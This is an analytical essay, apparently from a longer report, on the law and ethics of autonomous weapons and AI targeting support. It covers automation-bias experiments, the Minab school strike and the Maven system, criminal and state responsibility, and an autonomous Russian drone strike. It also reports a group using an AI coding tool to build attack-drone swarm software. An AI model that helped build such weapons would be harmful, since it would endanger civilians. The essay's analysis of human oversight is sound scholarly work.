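Shany and Shereshevsky's main argument is moral. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons follow the rules at least as well as people do. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to, so a soldier can always decline. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its instructions, so it could use force "all the time, against all legitimate targets", while soldiers use it selectively.

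Their best example comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because someone holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature and no longer simply a "Fascist".

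Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice rather than compassion, to try to avoid the obvious reply that soldiers also feel hatred and sometimes kill people the law protects. They care that the outcome stays open until the last moment, whether a soldier holds fire out of pity or on a whim. The soldier then remains more than an instrument, and the enemy can still hope. They connect this with human dignity because they think a dignified life includes the sense that nobody has decided in advance how it will end.

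Older versions of the dignity argument focus on what the machine lacks. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill. Other writers say that a machine treats its victim as a data point because it does not understand what a human life is. On these views, even a painless and lawful killing by a machine would wrong the person killed.

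Heller replies that most modern killing is already done without seeing the victims as individuals. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot make out the individual people below, and an artillery unit that fires back at a radar track does not see them at all. The victim of a long-range strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Heller also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that being killed by a person might be worse, because the victim would know that the killer could have shown mercy and chose not to.

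This is a strong answer to the claim that autonomous weapons introduce a new kind of wrong. It is a weaker defence of the weapons themselves, since someone who takes the dignity argument seriously could conclude that there is also something wrong with bombing strangers from 25,000 feet. Heller accepts that such arguments cannot really be refuted, because a person either shares their premises or does not. But he thinks few people would insist on human killers if machines killed fewer civilians.

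The strength of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on what the weapon replaces. Using a drone instead of an artillery shell removes little chance for mercy, because the gunner would never have seen the man holding up his trousers, but using it instead of a rifleman in the opposite trench removes the kind of moment Orwell described. The commander can still choose not to launch, but must choose before anyone has seen that man. An army could also program restraint, for example by having its drones ignore soldiers who are unarmed or running away. Shany and Shereshevsky admit this would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to do it. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of human choice.

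### Frightened soldiers and patient machines

More broadly, Heller objects that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls anger. Real soldiers are tired and afraid, and decades of psychological research show that people judge badly under such conditions.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had been making this case since the 2000s. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any strike that broke the rules encoded in it. He argued that a robot with no instinct for self-preservation could wait until it was sure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. He added that a robot would not be angry about a friend's death and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

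Arkin relied on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by unnecessarily hitting them or damaging their property.

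The survey is good evidence that real soldiers fall short of the ideal, but it does not show how often they attack the wrong people. A marine who kicks a civilian at a checkpoint may still be careful about whom he shoots. Nobody had built the robots, so Arkin also could not learn from the survey how they would have behaved.

Trabucco and Heller describe a case from Afghanistan that is closer to targeting. American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass in an area from which the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers assumed the people were men because none wore a headscarf, and mistook their sickles for guns. The people were women and girls who were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and wounded four.

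Trabucco and Heller link such errors to known human weaknesses. People under threat see what they expect to see, and in one experiment people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding one too. Being armed would not change a machine's perception, and the machine would not be tired or frightened. They conclude that machines may eventually do better than soldiers in at least some situations, but concede that machine judgment lagged behind human judgment when they wrote.

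The conclusion is reasonable, but training data can bias machines too. A classifier trained mostly on battlefield footage, which shows many more rifles than sickles, may well label a long, curved metal object a rifle. Another patrol might have noticed the grass, but every drone running the same software would tend to make the same error in the same scene.

Arkin's comparison also leaves out remotely piloted drones, which are often the most obvious alternative to autonomous ones. A remote pilot may be tired or bored, but isn't in danger from the women in the field and can keep watching them. An army can therefore take fear out of the decision without autonomy, although it may need autonomy if the enemy jams the pilot's signal.

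### What evidence would settle the question of accuracy

Trabucco and Heller propose dividing each legal rule into the tasks it requires, measuring how well soldiers and machines perform them, and estimating how far each could improve. This would show in which situations one does better than the other. One of their examples is a civilian truck carrying building supplies near enemy forces. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. If a machine gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81 percent of the time.

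A convincing trial would give soldiers, drone pilots and machines the same scenes, with the soldiers under realistic stress. The testers would need to know the correct answer for each scene. As in a test of surrender recognition, they would also need to use unfamiliar settings and count false positives and false negatives separately. The trial should also include opponents who try to fool the software.

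The trial would have to be large. If a machine makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. A perfect score on 27 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of more than 10 percent. To show that a machine strikes a protected person in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 cases involving protected people without a single wrongful strike.

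In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) go further and propose testing the whole arrangement in which an army uses the software, including the data, the people and the pace of operations. They want governments to supply this proof before using a system. They write mainly about decision support, but the point also applies to autonomous weapons, where a commander still chooses the area and the settings. The Pentagon has reported that new AI tools cut the time needed to check information about civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an army exercise, but Shoker and Dorsey observe that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy.

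Several lawyers should also judge each scene independently, and the researchers should publish how often the lawyers disagreed. A machine has probably made a mistake if its answer differs from one the lawyers agree on. If the lawyers are evenly divided, a score can only show which lawyers' answers the machine matched.

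## Does a human who approves the target supply the judgement?

A human who approves a target supplies judgement only if they can get information the software lacks and have the time and authority to act on it. Otherwise, the approval adds little beyond the person's name. Armies often respond to concerns about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a person involved, but in some of the arrangements this promise covers, the person never sees the target.

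### Approving, supervising and activating

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human oversight. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. With weapons, a person over the loop usually activates the weapon and leaves it to find its own targets.

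How much protection approval gives depends on what the approver can see. A drone pilot watching a man on video can see a rifle, an armband or raised hands right up to the moment of firing, while an officer approving a name on a list sees a file. The file may be better evidence of the man's status, since a few seconds of footage rarely show a lasting role in an armed group. But it cannot show whether he is surrendering, because it predates the attack.

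A supervisor who can stop a weapon may have the same video as the pilot, but the weapon strikes unless the supervisor objects. Suppose one person supervises six drones, and each gives ten seconds' notice before it strikes. If three find targets at once, the supervisor has about three seconds per target to decide whether the man is a fighter and whether he is lifting his hands or a rifle. The supervisor also needs a radio link that the enemy has not jammed.

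A person who only activates the weapon has to rely on reconnaissance from before launch. That reconnaissance may show that enemy soldiers held a wood that morning, but not which of them have since surrendered.

### Trusting the machine too much

Even a person who can see the relevant facts may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that deserves more trust.

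*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias. Its 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

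People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, because some of the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source. The study shows how readily people defer to a machine, but it doesn't measure how often deferring is a mistake.

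A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of answers, against 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

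They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion by far the more common error. This figure looks doubtful because only about half the advice was correct, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice, although they had scored 77 percent during practice. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

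The cadets' result is encouraging, but they were students taking part for a few bonus marks, and they were not under fire. The experiment also tested only whether they followed bad advice, so it could not show whether they would notice a danger that the system had failed to flag.

Participants in another study did far worse on a harder task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it had been. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, which was random, although the participants did not know that. They then chose whether to fire a missile.

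The robot had told the participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent before the robot spoke to 54 percent in those cases.

This memory test was not a realistic model of targeting, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to be. The West Point cadets could look at the aircraft again and compare it with the guide, whereas the drone participants had nothing left to check. The drone participants were also unsure of themselves, and those who deferred had been less confident to begin with. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports an older experiment in which 35 percent of participants, when asked to pick out a terrorist, chose the person an AI had named. Nobody in the group without the AI's advice chose that person.

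Better software does not necessarily solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a share *e* of the machine's recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss a share *m* of the wrong ones, then the share of recommendations that are both wrong and approved is

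*e* × *m*.

Suppose 10 percent of a machine's recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, so 2 percent of all recommendations are wrong but approved. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 4 percent but reviewers relax and miss half of the errors, the share that is wrong but approved is still 2 percent.

Giving a human the final decision can also lead to harm, because the human may wrongly overrule the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

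### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children, and Iranian state media put the total at 182.

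American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a decision support system from Palantir, and no autonomous weapon chose the school. Maven combines image recognition with many sources of data. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Kahn and colleagues write that twenty people in one American corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven in that war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

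Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, insisted that humans approved the strike, according to the aggregator Particle News. If both accounts are right, human approval added little in this case, and three kinds of error could explain why.

The best-documented error was in the intelligence. American officials believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CNN reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The Decoder, summarising later reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, describes flaws in an ageing target database and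 reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. A program or a person reading the old entry correctly would still have produced the wrong target.

No public evidence shows that the software malfunctioned, for example by mistaking one building for another, but it may have lacked a useful safeguard. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Leaving out such a check is a design failure, and the people who specified and bought the system share responsibility for it.

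Human review also failed, though it is not clear at which stage. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, and there was a fair amount of public information about the school. But reviewers who had only the outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

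In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, citing officials involved in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline goes further than these findings, in which overreliance on AI is only one of four causes.

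"Overreliance" could also mean two things. A reviewer may have had doubts and set them aside because Maven recommended the target, which would be automation bias. Or the military may have used Maven to replace the analysts who would have compared the photographs, so nobody was left to have doubts. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and attribute errors of the second kind to senior commanders rather than the individual operator. The public evidence on Minab fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not help much if they had nothing to compare.

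Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Palantir's software could have passed on a bad record without being at fault, and Amodei's statement describes the procedure but not what the human knew.

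The Pentagon could answer most of these questions. It opened a formal investigation in March, and Central Command received the findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the findings to be published. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November. The public therefore does not know what Maven displayed about the site, who reviewed it and for how long, or whether the missed note was somewhere the reviewers would have looked.

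### What would make approval real

Minab and the experiments suggest what a reviewer needs, most obviously time. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can work at once and planners may have reviewed some targets weeks before. If an independent check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. Twenty people working the same shift would have less than ten minutes for each target. One Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hurried reviews were probably wrong.

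Extra time does not help if the reviewer spends it rereading the same record. Suppose a database wrongly lists one target in every 1,000 as military. Ten officers who check each target against that database will all approve the wrong one. If one officer instead checks last week's satellite images, and would spot such an error nine times out of ten, the expected number of wrong strikes per 1,000 targets falls from one to 0.1. The second source has to be independent of the database, so a summary that Maven generates from the same database would not help.

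The reviewer also needs to know how often the system is wrong in the current conditions. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, so people can make sensible use of such information. A single average would not be enough. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. The system has probably improved since then, but a reviewer would still need separate figures for conditions such as fog.

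Refusing must also be a realistic option. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone, let participants approve or ignore a system's recommendations. Its discussion warns that oversight becomes ineffective if an AI narrows the choice to one suitable action and an unsuitable alternative. An officer reviewing a strike should be able to postpone it and ask for another photograph without having to justify the delay to a commander who wants a certain number of targets by evening.

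An army could test whether its reviewers use this freedom. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, to check whether they are paying attention. A targeting staff could do the same with invented targets that contain a detectable error, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and remove them before anyone could fire. The share of these targets that reviewers approved would be a direct estimate of *m*, which the army must know to say how much safety its human approval provides.

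Finally, somebody has to look again shortly before impact. A cruise missile flying at about 880 kilometres an hour takes 34 minutes to cover 500 kilometres. For a building, fresh images just before launch would usually be enough, because a building rarely becomes a school in half an hour, although whether children are inside can change in that time. For a soldier who may surrender, someone who can still divert the weapon or abort the attack has to look again seconds before the strike. This is the hardest condition to meet, and jamming can make it impossible.

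### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, but the directive also permits autonomous weapons, which select their own. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this ambiguity when the department kept the phrase from the 2012 version.

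The directive meets some of the conditions above. Operators must have training in what the system can and cannot do, and the controls must show its status and let them switch it off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Autonomous weapons aimed at people also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense may waive this for urgent military need. But the directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, and does not require a second source of information or a last look before impact.

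It also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven is probably outside the directive because it recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, even though its recommendations can determine what a missile hits. The people who approve those strikes still have to follow the law of armed conflict. But a policy that regulates the weapon and not the target list would have done little to protect the children in Minab, because the Tomahawks apparently hit the targets their operators had assigned.

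No newer version of the directive appears to be public. In July 2026, Tan called for an update to its definitions (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Vincent (2026) reports that the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

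Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if people can reliably foresee its effects, limit its operation as the law requires, and trace what it did back to whoever was responsible. They find that the law does not specify in general what type and degree of human involvement will ensure this. States disagree about whether the law requires human judgment or only lawful results, so SIPRI asks them to specify who must assess what, when, and for which places.

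Their framework was written for autonomous weapons, but it also applies to decision support. Approval by a named officer mostly helps with tracing. It helps with foreseeing and limiting the effects only if the officer understands the system and knows something about the target. SIPRI's question about timing is especially relevant to Minab, where an officer may have approved the strike that same day, using a description of the building that was about ten years out of date.

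## Who is responsible when software attacks a protected person?

When an autonomous drone kills a soldier who has surrendered, the state that sent it has probably broken the law of armed conflict, but quite possibly nobody has committed a war crime. The crimes that cover such a killing require a person to know that the soldier was out of the fight, and nobody would have known that if nobody was watching when he raised his hands.

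Suppose, in a war between two states, a captain orders an operator to send an autonomous drone to an enemy trench. A company has trained the drone's software to recognise soldiers but not signs of surrender. The operator launches the drone at 10:00, and at 10:05 jamming cuts the video link. At 10:20 a soldier in the trench sees the drone, drops his rifle and raises his hands, and ten seconds later the drone kills him.

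### What somebody must have known

Article 85(3)(e) of Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack a person "in the knowledge that he is *hors de combat*", if the attack is wilful and kills or seriously injures him. Article 8(2)(b)(vi) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, similarly makes it a crime to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered unconditionally. The court's list of elements requires the perpetrator to have been "aware of the factual circumstances that established this status". Article 30 of the Statute adds a general requirement of intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

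These crimes cover fewer attacks than the ban they enforce. Article 41 of the Protocol also protects a soldier whom the attacker *should* have recognised as surrendering, so a rifleman who carelessly overlooks raised hands violates the article without committing either crime.

### The operator

The operator could not have known of the surrender at 10:00, because the soldier had not yet surrendered, and had no picture by the time the soldier did so at 10:20. On these facts the operator is very probably innocent of both crimes. The drone's camera may have captured the raised hands, but under current law a machine cannot be guilty of a crime, as SIPRI (2022) notes.

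Now suppose the video link comes back, and the operator sees the soldier's hands go up, has a working abort button and does nothing. The operator now knows the soldier is surrendering, but the operator's only act was launching the drone 20 minutes earlier. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that treaties describe unlawful attacks as acts, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an attack counts. Most national legal systems can convict someone who lets harm happen despite a duty to prevent it, and Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to act against grave breaches that result from such failures. But the negotiators of the Rome Statute dropped a general provision on omissions.

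Bo, an international criminal lawyer, mainly discusses attacks on civilians. The case against this operator looks somewhat stronger, because liability for omissions is usually limited to crimes that require a particular result. The crime of killing a surrendered soldier requires a death, while the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians does not. The prosecution would still have to prove that the operator could have stopped the drone in time, which is doubtful with ten seconds' notice.

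### Recklessness and the decision to launch

If nobody knew about the surrender, a court could instead ask whether somebody took an unacceptable risk. A reckless person foresees that an act may cause a forbidden result and takes that risk without justification. Many European legal systems use a related idea called *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it. The operator may well have been reckless, because anyone who knows that a drone cannot recognise surrender can foresee that somebody in the trench might surrender before it arrives.

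According to SIPRI, the ICRC's commentary and several international judgments interpret "wilfully" in the Protocol to include recklessness. This makes it easier to convict someone when the victims are civilians, but it helps much less when the victim is a surrendered soldier, because Article 85(3)(e) separately requires the attacker to know that the soldier has surrendered. Many scholars think Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the International Criminal Court's judges also excluded *dolus eventualis* in the *Katanga* case. The table shows which states of mind would probably be enough to convict the person who launched the weapon.

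| State of mind | Attacking civilians (Protocol I) | Attacking a surrendered soldier (Protocol I) | Killing a surrendered soldier (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew and meant to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw the risk and took it | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Should have seen the risk but did not | No | No | No |

Even if states changed the treaties to cover recklessness, some operators would still be innocent. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of another article by Bo, says that the state of mind of people working with such software would often fall short of even these lower standards for guilt, because the software changes the conditions in which they think and decide. For instance, if the manufacturer has assured an operator that the drone spares anyone who surrenders, the operator may never consider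 the risk that it won't.

The operator's own country could still prosecute under its ordinary criminal or military law, which often covers reckless and negligent killing. But the decision to prosecute would then belong to the government whose army sent the drone.

Another possibility is to make the launch itself a war crime if the person responsible knew that the weapon could not recognise surrender. This would solve the problem of timing, because a court would only have to establish what the captain and the operator knew at 10:00, and could learn much of that from the orders and test reports. No such war crime exists today. According to SIPRI, failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although it can be evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

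The offence would be difficult to define without also covering ordinary artillery, since a shell cannot recognise surrender either. It would have to be limited to weapons that search for people after launch, used where there is a substantial chance that some of those people will surrender before the weapon strikes. At the invented rate used earlier, the chance that somebody in a platoon of 30 surrenders or is disabled within half an hour is about 26 percent. That is a serious risk but far below the near certainty that Article 30 seems to require, so only a new offence would cover it.

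Over a whole day, the chance that the drone will kill a protected soldier is almost 100 percent. Prosecutors could then argue that the captain knew such deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. They would still have to show that the drone was practically certain to strike one of the protected soldiers rather than someone else. If the captain expected it to kill everyone, denial of quarter might be the better charge.

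### The commander and the developer

The captain gave the order but knew no more about the surrender than the operator did. Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to offer a way to hold the captain responsible anyway. It makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew *or should have known* about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them, so a careless commander can be guilty. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) says that many people regard the commander's responsibility as a "panacea" for the accountability gap.

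Command responsibility does not apply here, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a crime by someone under the captain's command. The operator has not committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. The research project Rethinking SLIC raises the same objection. Command responsibility would apply if operators watched people surrender and let the strikes go ahead, provided a court accepted that as a crime and the captain should have known about it.

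Suppose prisoners tell the captain that evening how their comrade died, and the captain sends the same type of drone the next morning. The captain is now plainly reckless, and that should be easy to prove at a court martial. But the captain still does not know that any particular soldier will have surrendered by the time the second drone arrives.

Courts could also make the opposite mistake and blame an operator just for being at the controls. Bo cites aviation research which found that people kept holding pilots responsible for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. Courts could similarly scapegoat an operator who pressed a button on a captain's orders without having been told the software's limits.

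A programmer who deliberately trained a drone to hunt people with raised hands would intend the killings, and could be guilty even if the operator suspected nothing, because the Rome Statute covers committing a crime through an innocent person. A company is much more likely to have not trained the drone to recognize surrender because doing so was difficult or because the army had not asked for it. The Statute also covers people who supply the means for a crime, but only if they do so to facilitate it and someone else commits or attempts it.

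It may not be obvious who the developer is. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used Claude Code, a commercial AI programming tool, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. A rule that held everyone behind the code responsible would treat the group, which set out to build a weapon, the same as Anthropic, which made a general-purpose tool and says it disrupted the project.

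### The state

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaks an international obligation, even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. SIPRI describes this as a collective form of responsibility, which covers failures to act as well as actions. The soldier's government would not have to work out whether the captain, the operator or an official who approved the drone made the mistake.

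The state making the claim would still have to show that somebody broke a rule. The other state could argue that nobody could have recognised the surrender because the video link was down. But its army chose a weapon that could not recognise surrender and sent it to a place where people might surrender. The launch may therefore have breached the duty to take precautions, whatever happened to the link. It would also be odd to accept the argument, because an army could then avoid responsibility by making sure that nobody was watching.

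According to SIPRI, a state is responsible for a private company's mistakes if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. Even when neither applies, the state may have failed in its own duty to review new weapons before using them. Outsiders would struggle to prove that, because states do not have to publish these reviews.

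The responsible state must in principle pay compensation, but the soldier's family depends on its own government to make the claim, since individuals cannot bring cases before the International Court of Justice. That court also ruled in 2012 that a state is immune from lawsuits in another country's courts over what its armed forces did there during a war. Governments sometimes set up special claims commissions. In 2009 one awarded Eritrea and Ethiopia more than $160 million each for violations connected with their war of 1998–2000, but apparently neither has paid the other.

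### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In August the *New York Times* reported that the drone had chosen its final target without a human pilot. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes a CSIS analyst who called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

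Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that this drone's group of about six sent no radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing which types of object it had learned to attack. They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would look for something like a propane tank.

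Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and blew up near people sheltering below.

The whole account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although reporters photographed the same type of computer in the wreckage of two other drones. If the account is right, the software flew the drone into a building, as a missile or a badly piloted drone might have done, and did not mistake three people for a propane tank. We can therefore learn little from the strike about whether software can recognise protected people.

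It can be hard to blame anyone for particular deaths. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, asks who intended them, since the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". He concludes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the enforcement gap is widening. Once a drone loses contact, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, but international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution, even if the attack breaks the duty to verify targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

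The gap he describes is real, but it may be narrower in Zaporizhzhia than he suggests. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes it a military objective. If this one was civilian and the operators knew it, they may have committed the separate war crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects, which does not require a death. A prosecutor would not have to prove that they intended the three deaths, or explain what the software did in the last few seconds. In the surrendering soldier's case, the trench was a lawful target, so there is no such alternative charge.

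Holding companies liable could help victims, because companies have money and usually lack the immunity that protects states, but much would depend on which company. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but said that it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot track them once resellers have them. Whoever wrote the targeting software had far more influence over what the drone attacked than Nvidia did. But if that was a Russian firm working for the Russian army, the families are unlikely to succeed in a Russian court.

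The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear claims about Russian attacks committed after Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022. Victims in Ukraine can file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. They would not have to prove what any operator or programmer knew, but the register only records claims and does not pay them.

### Is existing law enough?

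Opponents of new rules reply that a human always chose to use the weapon. *Warfare* (2026), a reference article on lethal autonomous weapons, makes this point and calls the human operator a better candidate for blame than the tool. It accepts that blaming the operator may seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable.

Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, places the autonomous weapon at the centre of four "layers of control". Political leaders decide whether to fight with such weapons, officials review and approve them, developers determine how the weapons recognise targets, and users decide how to use them in an attack. He argues that all these people act through the machine, so existing law is sufficient in most cases. He proposes only one modest change to the rules on responsibility, which concerns the people who review weapons.

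This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't show that any of these people committed the crime in Article 85(3)(e). The captain chose to use the drone, but that doesn't show that the captain knew a soldier had surrendered.

Heller replies more convincingly that the law has always left some wrongful deaths unpunished. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, believing it to be a tank, has not committed a war crime, and neither has one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this gap. Bo answers that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. She suggests that armies too readily call a strike a "mistake" when it results from failures throughout the system, and that software can make it harder to hold anyone responsible because it involves more people and more steps. She also doubts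 that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers make mistakes. When she wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software.

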